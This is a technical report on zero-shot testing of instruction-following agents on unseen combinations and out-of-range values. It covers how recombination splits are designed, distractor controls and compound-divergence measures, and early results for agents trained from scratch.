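# Testing instruction-following agents on unseen combinations and out-of-range values

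## What do these tests measure, and how do interpolation, recombination and extrapolation differ?

An instruction-following agent receives an instruction, observes its environment and chooses actions to carry the instruction out. For example, if the instruction is "put the red cup on the tray", a robot arm with a camera has to find the cup among the other things on the table, grasp it and set it on the tray. Researchers build such agents for grid worlds (boards of squares on which a simulated figure moves and picks things up), simulated rooms and physical robots. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the instruction and the observations so far into the next action. An episode is one attempt at a task, and the success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent carries out the instruction.

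Suppose an agent was trained on red bowls, blue bowls and blue cups, and now handles all three without error. It may have learned what "red" and "cup" mean, or it may have learned a separate routine for each phrase. Both kinds of learning produce the same actions on every task it has practised, but an episode with a red cup can distinguish them. Tests on unseen combinations and out-of-range values serve this purpose. They are normally zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no training or demonstrations on the test conditions.

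Much of the vocabulary for these tests comes from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which reviews agents that learn by trial and reward. Its zero-shot condition allows a single episode, with no second attempt. A policy with memory can still adjust within that episode, as a walking robot might after its first slip on ice. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) contrasts this with few-shot testing, where the robot may explore the new ground, refine its gait and repeat the task.

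### The task as a context

Researchers usually model a task of this kind as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R, and a distribution over starting states. To describe a family of related tasks, they add a set of contexts C and call the result a contextual Markov decision process.

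A context c is everything that stays fixed for one episode and defines the task, including the instruction, the objects, their starting positions and the physics. The environment draws c from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode. The starting state, the transitions, the reward and the agent's observations may all depend on c. Kirk and colleagues formalize the requirement that c stay fixed by treating it as part of the state and giving probability zero to any step from (s, c) to (s′, c′) in which c′ differs from c.

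An experiment then needs two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. The agent learns only in contexts from C_train, and its test score is

J(π) = the average, over contexts c drawn from C_test, of the expected return of policy π in c,

where the return is the total reward of an episode. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, J(π) is simply the success rate on the test contexts. The same average over C_train gives the training score, and the training score minus the test score is the generalisation gap. Test contexts are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same conditions as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the designer deliberately kept their conditions out of training.

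The instruction is part of the context because it determines what counts as success. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an empty grid with a goal either to the right or to the left of the agent. Moving the goal reverses which steps earn reward but doesn't change how the steps move the agent. The paper also proves that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy takes the context as an input. In the grid, the best step from the same square is right in one context and left in the other, so a policy that sees only the square must get one of them wrong. For an instruction-following agent, the instruction is the part of the context that supplies this information. Friction or the weight of an object may stay hidden, and the agent then has to infer them from the results of its actions.

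*DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the instruction l in the reward r(s, a, l), the transition rule P(s′ | s, a, l) and the policy π(a | s, l). One of its test beds is BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "put the yellow key next to a green ball". *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a task as a starting state paired with an instruction, and the instruction affects only the reward. That fits most tabletop tasks, since asking for a cup instead of a bowl doesn't change the physics of the table. The paper uses disjoint sets of instructions for training and testing, but pairs both with the same space of starting states. Under this split, a red cup can be visible throughout training as long as no training instruction asks for it. Whether "red cup" counts as unseen therefore depends on whether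 the designer means unseen in the scene or in the instructions.

Most tests vary several properties of the context, such as colour, object type, distance and friction, which are called context dimensions here. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a tuple z = (z₁, …, z_K) with one entry per dimension. In its drone-racing experiments, the entries are the track, the size of the gate openings and sometimes the speed of the expert pilot that supplies the demonstrations. A cell is one specific combination of values, such as red and cup. Training rarely covers every cell, because the number of cells is the product of the number of values in each dimension. Ten colours, ten object types and ten places already make 1,000 cells. Training can miss combinations even when the command set is small. *H3-World* (2026), on a model that carries out commands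 for a game character and its camera, counts 135 valid combinations of actions, of which 83 occur in training.

### Three kinds of test

Kirk and colleagues explain the possible tests with two physical quantities, a friction coefficient f and a gravity strength g. During training, either one varies from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. On a chart with friction on one axis and gravity on the other, the training contexts form two edges of a square that meet at the corner (1, 1).

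An interpolation test uses new episodes or values inside the region that training covered. The contexts (f = 0.5, g = 1) and (f = 1, g = 1) qualify, and so does (f = 0.7, g = 1), even if no training episode had a friction of exactly 0.7.

A recombination test combines values that each occurred in training but never together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation and give the examples (f = 0.5, g = 0.5) and (f = 0.5, g = 0.9), where f is friction and g is gravity.

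An extrapolation test uses at least one value outside the range or set of values used in training. At (f = 1.1, g = 1.5), both values are above the training range. At (f = 0.2, g = 0.5), only the friction is new.

To classify a test context, let V_i be the range or set of values that each dimension i took in training. If any value in the context falls outside its V_i, the test is extrapolation. If every value falls inside but training left that region of combinations empty, it is recombination. Otherwise it is interpolation. A context with only one out-of-range value is therefore classified the same way as one in which every value is out of range, so careful researchers also report how many dimensions are out of range. Ndir and colleagues point out that a designer can deliberately extrapolate along one dimension while interpolating along another.

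The next table applies the procedure to the tray task, with invented training sets.

| Dimensions | Training | Interpolation | Recombination | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, object type | red bowl, blue bowl, blue cup | blue cup at a new spot within the usual area | red cup | green cup; red jug |
| Distance to the tray | 1 to 3 metres | 2.2 metres | impossible with one dimension | 5 metres |
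| Distance, object type | bowl at 1 to 3 metres, cup at 1 to 2 metres | cup at 1.4 metres | cup at 2.8 metres | cup at 5 metres |

In the last row, only the pairing of a cup with 2.8 metres is new, because the agent has already covered that distance with bowls. Someone who looked only at cups would call this extrapolation, since no cup in training was that far away.

Many papers sort test contexts into only two groups, inside and outside the training ranges. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) follow Kirk and colleagues in drawing three disjoint sets of 20 contexts, one for training, one for testing inside the training ranges and one for testing outside them. They run ten episodes per context and do not update the network during the tests. This design cleanly separates inside from outside, but where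 training has left some combinations empty, an "inside" score can mix interpolation with recombination. In the friction example, (0.5, 0.5) counts as inside because it lies within the limits of both quantities.

A recombination test must meet two conditions. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) defines the problem by the first, that training and test combinations do not overlap, so a small blue cube is a valid test item exactly when its probability in training is zero. This condition alone would also admit a cube in a colour that never appeared in training. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) adds the second, that every component of the test items must have occurred somewhere in training. The held-out command in *H3-World* meets both conditions because its character part and its camera part each occur in other training pairs,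 although a single pair can show only that recombination is possible, not how often it succeeds. The held-out pairings in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), a study of robot picking, also meet both conditions, because training includes every object and every region of the workspace but not every object in every region.

### What lies between two values

Kirk and colleagues use the convex hull to define recombination. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and the straight line between any two points in the region. On a flat chart, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. They classify a test context as combinatorial interpolation if it lies inside the hull of the training contexts but away from those contexts, and as extrapolation if it lies outside the hull.

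Their own numbers do not quite fit this. The two training edges run from (0.5, 1) to (1, 1) and from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), so their convex hull is a triangle in which f + g is never less than 1.5. The examples (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) have sums of 1 and 1.4, so both lie outside the hull. They do lie inside the square, or more generally the box, formed by taking the range of each dimension separately. The phrase "seen independently but never together" describes this box, and *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* also uses it when it lets the test cover the full product of the component values. This report uses the box to define a recombination test.

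The context (0.8, 0.8) lies inside the triangle, halfway between the training contexts (0.6, 1) and (1, 0.6), so a policy that blends its responses to those two may do well there. No blend of training contexts gives (0.5, 0.5), where the ground is slippery and the robot is light at the same time. An agent that succeeds there has learned either how the two effects combine or a response that happens to suit both.

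Hulls and ranges make sense only for dimensions whose values have an order, such as distance. If training covers 1 to 1.5 metres and 2.5 to 3 metres, a test at 2 metres is still interpolation because it falls in the gap between them, while a test at 5 metres is extrapolation because it lies past the end. Colour names have no such order, so no colour lies between red and blue. Kirk and colleagues call ordered dimensions ordinal and unordered ones cardinal, and they note that the hull of a cardinal dimension contains only the values sampled in training. A designer who varies colour alone can therefore test only a colour from training or a new one. Familiar colours can create an unseen condition only through their pairing with something else.

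Mitra and colleagues test both recombination and extrapolation in one paper. They test recombination by flying a racing drone on held-out pairings of a familiar track with a familiar gate size. In a separate preliminary study with an onboard camera, they keep one venue out of training. This is extrapolation because the venue is an unseen category, even though nothing about it is "further" than the old ones. Kirk and colleagues rank unseen categories as the hardest case.

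Whether a test requires interpolation or extrapolation also depends on how the designer encodes each dimension. Colour encoded as an angle on a hue wheel has intermediate values, and an image of an orange cup resembles images of red and yellow cups. The word "orange" has no similar relation to the words "red" and "yellow". If an agent learned its vocabulary only from training episodes with red and yellow cups, an orange cup therefore tests interpolation in the image and extrapolation in the instruction.

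A numerical scale also doesn't guarantee that the right behaviour changes smoothly along it. Benad and colleagues build environments in which one context dimension is either +1 or −1, and −1 reverses the effect of every motor command. A policy that averages the correct responses to the two settings pushes in neither direction and fails in both. With mass or gravity, though, a compromise policy can often do tolerably well across the range. So a good score between two friction levels is not evidence that the agent can tell apart two settings that require opposite actions.

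### Systematicity and productivity

Recombination tests draw on older work on language. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) used the term "systematicity" to mean that some abilities come together. For example, a native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a huge phrase book, by contrast, could know one sentence without knowing the other. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) turned systematicity into a test for neural networks. The network is trained on words a and b separately, never together, and then tested on the combination, provided that it is plausible given the rest of the data. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" should understand "brown cat". The agent with three separate routines for its bowls and cups is like the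 phrase-book learner, so it fails on the red cup.

Productivity is the ability to handle inputs longer or larger than any in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn took it to mean an unlimited capacity that rests on finite means, just as someone who knows how to add can work out sums nobody has written down. They preferred to argue from systematicity, because a sceptic can deny that any real speaker has an unlimited capacity but can hardly deny that understanding one of the two sentences about John goes with understanding the other. Hupkes and colleagues test productivity by training on shorter sequences and testing on longer ones.

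Kirk and colleagues match productivity in agents to extrapolation along any ordered dimension, for example when a robot stacks more blocks than it did in training. The comparison fits block counts and instruction lengths well, because the larger task repeats a step that the agent already knows. It fits physical quantities less well, since a friction of 1.1 does not consist of more of anything the agent has practised. It does not fit unseen categories. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves observed that vocabulary really does work like a phrase book, since knowing the word "cat" does not help with "deciduous conifer". Failure on an unseen colour word therefore does not show that an agent lacks systematicity or productivity.

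### Why random seeds are not enough

All three tests require the designer to choose which contexts go into training. In what Kirk and colleagues call a controllable environment, the designer can train on a single value, a small set of values or the whole range for each dimension, then test inside or outside the training values. If the designer makes these choices independently for each dimension, training covers every combination of the chosen values, leaving none to hold out. A recombination test therefore requires a link between dimensions, such as "gravity varies only while friction is 1". The most extreme design has one training context and many different test contexts. Researchers use it mainly for changes in appearance, with the aim of moving a robot from one simulator into the real world.

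Many environments do not allow such choices. In Procgen, a suite of 16 video games from OpenAI, a program generates each level from a random seed, and the standard procedure is to train on 200 seeds and test on the full distribution of levels. The seed is formally a context because it fixes the level for the episode, but as Benjamins and colleagues remark, it has no semantic content. Seed 150 does not lie between seeds 100 and 200 in any useful sense, and seed 5,000 is not further out. Experimenters therefore have no range to go beyond and no values to recombine, and can choose only how many levels to train on: one, a few, or all except a handful kept for testing. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that used the first option. The other two measure whether an agent has memorised its levels or can play new ones of the same sort, which is at most interpolation in a broad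 sense.

The researcher cannot check afterwards whether a test level is new either. A test level may combine a wide river with fast traffic, but the researcher cannot tell from the seed whether any of the 200 training levels did too. The seed also doesn't show how difficult a level is. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows that levels in Procgen's "easy" mode differ greatly in difficulty and that some are harder than levels in "hard" mode, so a low score on a new level may be due mostly to its difficulty rather than its novelty. In the game Leaper, a user cannot even set the number of lanes to cross.

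The problem is widespread, since 21 of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogue rely at least partly on seeds. Random generation is often the only practical way to produce enough variety in layouts, so they favour a mixture in which the researcher fixes the dimensions under study and the generator fills in the rest. BabyAI and MiniHack, a family of small dungeon worlds with a language for describing levels, both combine seeds with controllable dimensions. Tan and colleagues modified Procgen to expose more than 200 parameters across its 16 games and added a function that reads out the context of each episode. Their version has no standard protocol, and they warn that studies with different parameter settings will be hard to compare.

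## How is a set of unseen combinations chosen?

A designer who controls the context dimensions still has to decide which cells to train on and which to keep for the test. That decision affects how hard a recombination test is and what a failure on it means. The grids below show the choice for two dimensions, with ● marking a training cell and ○ a test cell.

### One pair, a block, a random fraction or a diagonal

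The smallest design keeps back a single pair.

| | cup | bowl | plate | jug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | ○ | ● | ● | ● |
| **green** | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **blue** | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **yellow** | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The agent practises with three other kinds of red object and with cups in three other colours, so it has good evidence about what both words mean. But the test uses only one unseen combination, the red cup. If red cups happen to be hard to see against the table, the score reflects that difficulty as well as the agent's ability to recombine words.

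A held-out block contains several test cells. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) used one in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* to test agents in a grid world and a simulated 3D room. They divided the colours into a large set c and a small set ĉ (red and green), and the shapes into a large set s and a small set ŝ (hat and ice lolly). The large sets had eight members each. The agent trained on c × s, ĉ × s and c × ŝ, where × pairs every member of one set with every member of the other, and met ĉ × ŝ only in the test. That gives 96 training cells and four test cells.

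Here is a block of two colours and three shapes in a grid of 8 colours and 10 shapes.

| | cup | bowl | jug | plate | ball | box | book | hat | lamp | vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **green** | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **blue** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **yellow** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
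| **pink** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **grey** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **black** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **white** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The block takes 2 × 3 = 6 of the 80 cells and leaves 74 for training. Red and green each still occur with seven shapes, and cup, bowl and jug each occur with six colours, so training still covers every word in the test instructions. A larger block leaves less evidence about the held-out words. The largest possible block covers all but one colour and all but one shape, leaving one full row and one full column, or 17 cells, for training.

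One dimension can also be the verb. Hill and colleagues trained an agent to find 43 kinds of object and to lift 31 of them, then told it to lift the other 12. The block here is the 12 cells that pair "lift" with those objects.

Instead of a block, the designer can draw the test cells at random.

| | cup | bowl | plate | jug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | ● | ● | ○ | ● |
| **green** | ○ | ● | ● | ○ |
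| **blue** | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **yellow** | ● | ○ | ● | ● |

In *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018) trained an agent to follow navigation commands and answer questions in a maze. They chose the unseen combinations by drawing word pairs at random and removing them from both the commands and the questions. A pair could be an object and a colour, an object and a spatial relation such as "east", or two objects. They varied the share of pairs removed from 12.5 to 90 per cent to measure how performance changed as more pairs were removed.

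When a large fraction of combinations is held out, random drawing can remove a value from training altogether. If a designer holds out 72 of the 80 cells in the larger grid, each shape has about a 41 per cent chance of losing all eight of its colours, so on average about four of the ten shapes would have no training cell. Yu and colleagues' agent could still meet such an object in commands that name no colour. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, avoid this by sampling training tasks for a simulated robot so that every value appears at least once.

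Training on only the diagonal meets that constraint with the fewest cells. In the next grid, the rows represent cubes and the columns represent plates.

| | red plate | green plate | blue plate | yellow plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red cube** | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| **green cube** | ○ | ● | ○ | ○ |
| **blue cube** | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ |
| **yellow cube** | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● |

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) used this design for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models. The demonstrations show each of four cubes going onto the plate of its own colour, and the test uses the 12 mismatched pairs. The demonstrations include all eight component skills (picking up each of the four cubes and placing an object on each of the four plates), but they cover only 25 per cent of the cells, compared with 92.5 per cent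 in the 8-by-10 block. Because each cube colour occurs with only one plate colour, it is debatable whether the agent has a fair chance to learn the two colour words separately.

Several patterns lie between the diagonal and the full grid. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) named most of them in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. They wanted to save effort in collecting robot demonstrations, but the combinations each pattern leaves out also form a test set. If N dimensions have k values each, covering every combination takes on the order of k^N changes to the robot's surroundings, while covering every value takes on the order of kN. With five dimensions of four values each, the totals are roughly 1,000 and 20. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) adds a "V" pattern for policies that respond to one property in the instruction and neglect another.

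| Pattern | Training cells in a 4×4 grid | Cells left over |
|---|---|---|
| Single factor | one row: 4 | 12, each with an unseen value |
| Diagonal | 4 | 12 |
| L | one row and one column: 7 | 9 |
| Stair | the diagonal and the steps between its cells: 7 | 9 |
| V | one column, the diagonal and the line of cells below it: 9 | 7 |

The L and the stair have the same number of cells but arrange them differently. If the rows are colours and the columns are objects, three of the four colours in the L appear with only one object, while three of the four in the stair appear with two. The single-factor pattern cannot be used to test recombination, because every cell it leaves out contains a value that never appeared in training.

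With three or more dimensions, unseen combinations can be new to different degrees. In one task from Wang and colleagues, a robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 combinations. For each held-out combination, they count how many of its three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) occurred in training. One of their training sets has 16 combinations that together contain every possible pair exactly once. Such a set can be built by numbering the values in each dimension from 0 to 3 and choosing the button whose number is the remainder when the object number plus the container number is divided by 4. Every pair in the 48 held-out combinations has then occurred in training, and only the triples are new.

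Yang and colleagues also use a three-part task with two values per part, training on two combinations and testing on the other six. The two training combinations cover all six values, so they share none, and each test combination contains only one pair of values seen together in training. Both experiments hold out triples of familiar values, but the robot in the second has much less relevant training to draw on.

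Longer instructions may not fit a grid. In *COVR*, Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2021) sorted questions about sets of photographs by yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question involves counting or mentions an attribute. They picked two properties, removed every training question that had both, and tested only on questions that had both. A model might train on "There are 3 dogs" and "What is the black dog holding?" and then have to judge "There are 3 black dogs". The same method would work for instructions to an agent, for example by holding out those with both a negation and a colour.

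### What makes a split valid

Every value in a recombination test must have occurred in training, or a failure may reflect only an unknown word. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that makes this condition precise and also shows what else can go wrong. Write an instruction as l = (l₁, …, l_n), let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution, and let Δ be the difference in the policy's average loss between the two. Then, for any part l_i,

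|Δ| ≤ M · ( ‖q(l_i) − p(l_i)‖ + E‖q(l₋ᵢ | l_i) − p(l₋ᵢ | l_i)‖ + E‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖ ),

where M is an upper limit on the loss, l₋ᵢ stands for the other parts of the instruction, z is the scene and the robot's state, a is the action, E is an average over training instructions, and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. The terms measure changes in how often a value occurs, in which other values accompany it, and in the scenes and actions that go with a given instruction. A recombination test should change which values occur together and keep the other changes small.

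A single occurrence of each value in training technically satisfies the condition, but the agent may fail on a word it has seen only once because it has had too little practice with it. In another of their splits, Bogin and colleagues held out 65 random word pairs and required each word to appear at least 50 times in training.

The test scenes must also make both words necessary. If the only cup on the table is red, an agent that ignores "red" will still pick up the right object. The other objects in the scene, called distractors, should therefore each share one attribute with the target. If a red cup sits next to a red bowl and a blue cup, an agent that understands only "cup" will choose correctly just half the time. Hill and colleagues used rooms with two objects, where the distractor matched the target sometimes in colour and sometimes in shape. If the two kinds of distractor are equally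 common, an agent that understands only the shape word scores 75 per cent, because it is always right when the shapes differ and guesses when they match. A score near 75 per cent is therefore no evidence that the agent combines the words.

Distractors, the other objects in a scene, can undermine a carefully designed split. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, introduced gSCAN, a grid-world benchmark that includes a test on the unseen phrase "yellow square". Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, found that the agent needed both words in only 62.7 per cent of the test's examples. Colour alone was enough in 25.2 per cent and shape alone in 10.6 per cent. Simple commands such as "the circle" also came with fewer distractors than longer ones, so the chance of guessing correctly depended on the wording. Wu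 and colleagues build better scenes by changing one attribute in the command and adding an object that fits the altered command.

Training scenes need competing objects too. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, point out that when a scene permits only one valid task, a policy can score highly while barely using the instruction. Such a policy has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the instruction means. If it later fails on new combinations, the cause may be these training scenes rather than a general inability to recombine. Bogin and colleagues measured a similar effect with photographs. When they replaced the carefully chosen distractor images in training with random ones, accuracy on their ordinary test set fell from 67.6 to 56.9 per cent.

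The test scenes should be no harder physically than the training scenes. Changing a cup's colour does not change how to grasp it, but a new pairing of object and place may require a longer reach, and a new pairing of verb and object may require a different grip. Hill and colleagues note that in their simulated room an object's shape hardly matters for lifting it but matters somewhat for putting it on a bed or tray. Their 12 held-out objects for lifting also differ in kind from the 31 used in lifting practice, because eight of the 12 are vehicles, such as a bus and a helicopter, and none of the 31 are.

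Robot researchers have several ways to tell whether a robot misunderstood an instruction or carried it out badly. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) matches each combined task with simpler tasks that each use one constraint, keeping the physical set-up and candidate objects the same. It scores the combination only if the robot has solved all the simpler tasks. Guo and colleagues restrict the test to movements that the robot has practised and score its choice of task separately from its execution. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) has seven tasks per robot platform for elements of the instruction and eight for physical operations such as pouring and stacking. Its 12 held-out tasks combine the two, so results on the separate tasks help to locate the cause of a failure.

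Another control is to train a second model with nothing held out and test it on the same cells. If that model also does badly, the cells are hard for some reason other than novelty. Bogin and colleagues did this and gave the second model about as much training data as the first, so that the amount of data could not explain a difference between their scores.

The test cells should also not be used to choose the model's settings. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) divided a grid of eight colours and four shapes into 17 cells for training, four for validation and 11 for testing. Their models classify images rather than act, but an agent experiment could use the same division. The validation cells were a poor guide to test performance on scenes with two objects, where one fine-tuned model scored 99 per cent on the validation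 cells and 80 per cent on the test cells. The researchers attribute this gap to the small number of very distinct labels in the validation set.

### Never named, never the target, never visible

The held-out pair must not appear in any training instruction, but it can still appear in the training scenes, so "unseen" can mean at least three things.

| Status of the pair in training | Does an instruction name it? | Does the agent act on it? | Does it appear in scenes? |
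|---|---|---|---|
| Never named | no | yes | yes |
| Never the target | no | no | yes |
| Never visible | no | no | no |

Two gSCAN tests show the difference between the upper rows. In training, Ruis and colleagues let yellow squares be targets but referred to them without the colour word, for example as "the square" or "the small square". The agent had therefore walked to yellow squares many times, and only the phrase with the colour word was new in the test. Red squares were never targets in training, although *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020) notes that they appeared as background objects.

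If red squares appear in the training scenes but are never the target, an agent could learn that a red square is never the right destination. That inference would be reasonable, but it would make the agent fail the test even if it understood both words. Removing red squares from the training scenes prevents this, but the agent then has to recognise a combination of colour and shape it has never seen. Hill and colleagues did this in one grid-world experiment by training on half of the colour–shape pairs, both as targets and as distractors, and testing on the other half.

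The same distinction applies to verbs. In one version of the lifting experiment, the agent had found the 12 test objects but never lifted them, so the test required a new pairing of action and object. In another, it had lifted all 43 objects, but only on instructions that gave a colour, such as "lift a green object", so the pairing was practised but the phrase was new. The test instructions were the same in both versions, and the agent succeeded almost every time in both, so the difference hardly mattered in that room.

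In a separate condition, Yu and colleagues removed some object words from all commands and questions but let the agent learn them as one-word answers. These words are still new values for the instructions, so the test is extrapolation, which is also what Yu and colleagues call it.

### Splits built from distributions

All of these designs rely on the designer to judge which cells to hold out. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure how well a split isolates recombination and to construct better splits. It calls the basic elements of the examples atoms and the combinations of those elements compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and a test question is "Who produced Inception?". The names, verbs and question forms are atoms that occur in both training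 and test, but their combination in the test question is new. In a grid of colours and shapes, the atoms are the values and the compounds are the cells.

A good split, on this view, has similar atoms and different compounds in training and test. To measure similarity, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

where p_k and q_k are the shares of item k in training and test. The coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no item in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which treats training and test alike, and accept a divergence of at most 0.02. For compounds they set α to 0.1, because they care more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about how often.

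With two colours and two objects, the training set can consist of red bowls and blue cups in equal numbers, and the test set of red cups and blue bowls in equal numbers. Each colour and each object appears in half the examples in each set, so the atom divergence is 0. No colour-object combination appears in both sets, so the compound divergence is 1.

Suppose 10 per cent of the training episodes now use the test cells, 5 per cent each for red cups and blue bowls. The atoms remain balanced. The compound coefficient becomes 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.79, so the compound divergence falls from 1 to about 0.21. With α = 0.5 it would fall only to 0.68. With a low α, even rare training exposure to the test combinations greatly reduces a split's compound divergence.

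The same calculation shows a weakness of block designs. In the 8-by-10 example, red and green appear in 14 of the 74 training cells but in every test cell. If all cells within each set are equally common, the coefficient is 2 × √(7/74 × 1/2) ≈ 0.43 for the colours and 3 × √(6/74 × 1/3) ≈ 0.49 for the shapes, so the atom divergences are 0.57 and 0.51, far above the limit of 0.02. A low test score might therefore reflect a weakness with red and green things in general. The designer can check this by testing red balls and black cups, which are training cells. If the agent handles those but fails on red cups, the failure is not due to unfamiliar words.

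Spreading the held-out cells evenly avoids the imbalance. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, for example, trains each object in three of five regions and tests it in the other two, so every object loses the same number of cells. The 4×4 diagonal is also balanced, with an atom divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 1. By both measures it is a better split than the block, but it gives the agent far less evidence about the separate words. The divergences compare the training and test data but do not measure whether the training data are sufficient to learn from.

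The method is most useful when examples have many parts, because hand-picked splits can then be much easier than they look. Keysers and colleagues built a set of about 239,000 questions that a model must translate into database queries. When they split it so that each query pattern appears in either the training set or the test set but not both, the compound divergence is just 0.008, since most smaller combinations still occur in both sets. Their procedure reaches about 0.7. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples one at a time, choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. Random choices along the way produce several different splits with the same divergences.

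The designer can adjust a test's difficulty by setting the target compound divergence. When Keysers and colleagues raised it in steps of 0.1, accuracy fell steadily. Three types of neural network scored above 95 per cent on random splits but averaged below 20 per cent on splits with maximum divergence. Compound divergence explained 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy across splits, while differences in length explained 11 to 22 per cent.

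The procedure requires a complete record of how each example was built, which is available when a program generates the data from rules. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts it to data not generated from rules. It replaces the limit on atom divergence with the simpler requirement that every atom occur at least once in training, then swaps examples between the training and test sets to raise the compound divergence.

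This work has hardly benefited agents that act in a scene so far. Keysers and colleagues also applied their method to SCAN, where a model translates commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into action sequences, but SCAN has no scene in which to carry them out. The closest grounded case is probably a dataset of first-person kitchen videos, introduced in *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues, 2024). Its atoms are 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes, and its split has an atom divergence below 0.02 and a compound divergence above 0.6. A model watches three clips and predicts the description of the fourth, but chooses no actions. The description might combine "cut" with "celery" when the model has seen each word only in other pairings.

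To apply the method to an acting agent, the designer would have to decide what counts as an occurrence of a compound. If a red square appears only in the background of a thousand training scenes, the compound is common when the designer counts every visible object but absent when the designer counts only targets or instructions. The same split could therefore have low compound divergence by one count and high divergence by another.

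## How well do agents trained from scratch handle unseen combinations?

An agent trained from scratch starts with random network weights and learns to understand words, see and move during the experiment. Its designers know everything it has encountered, so they can be certain that a held-out combination is new to it. Researchers ran the best-known tests of such agents in simulated worlds between 2017 and 2020. The agents usually coped well with new pairs of a colour and a shape. They did worse with new pairs of an action and an object if they had practised the action on only a few objects, and they could fail completely on the word "not".

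### Colours, shapes and places

Yu and colleagues credit two 2017 agents, both trained in simulated 3D worlds, with following short instructions that contained new word combinations. One of them, described in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding* (Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2017), learned in an adapted version of the video game Doom. The agent sees a room in the first person, receives an instruction such as "Go to the short green torch" and has to reach the correct one of five objects within 30 steps. It was trained on 55 instructions and tested on 15 others with unseen pairings of attribute and object. In the easy mode, the objects stand in a row in front of the agent. In the medium mode, they are scattered but in view, and in the hard mode, the agent may have to turn around to find them.

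The table gives success rates in per cent for two versions of the network.

| Mode | Gated attention, trained instructions | Gated attention, held-out instructions | Concatenation, trained instructions | Concatenation, held-out instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 81 | 100 | 80 |
| Medium | 89 | 75 | 80 | 54 |
| Hard | 83 | 73 | 24 | 12 |

All the scores come from new arrangements of objects, so the trained and held-out columns differ only in whether the instruction is new. The two networks combine image and instruction differently. Concatenation places the two sets of features side by side and leaves the later layers to relate them. Gated attention turns the instruction into 64 numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies each one by a feature map, a grid that records where some visual feature occurs. For "green pillar", the network can keep the maps that respond to green things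 and to pillars and suppress the others. This seems well suited to unseen combinations, because each word can act on its own maps.

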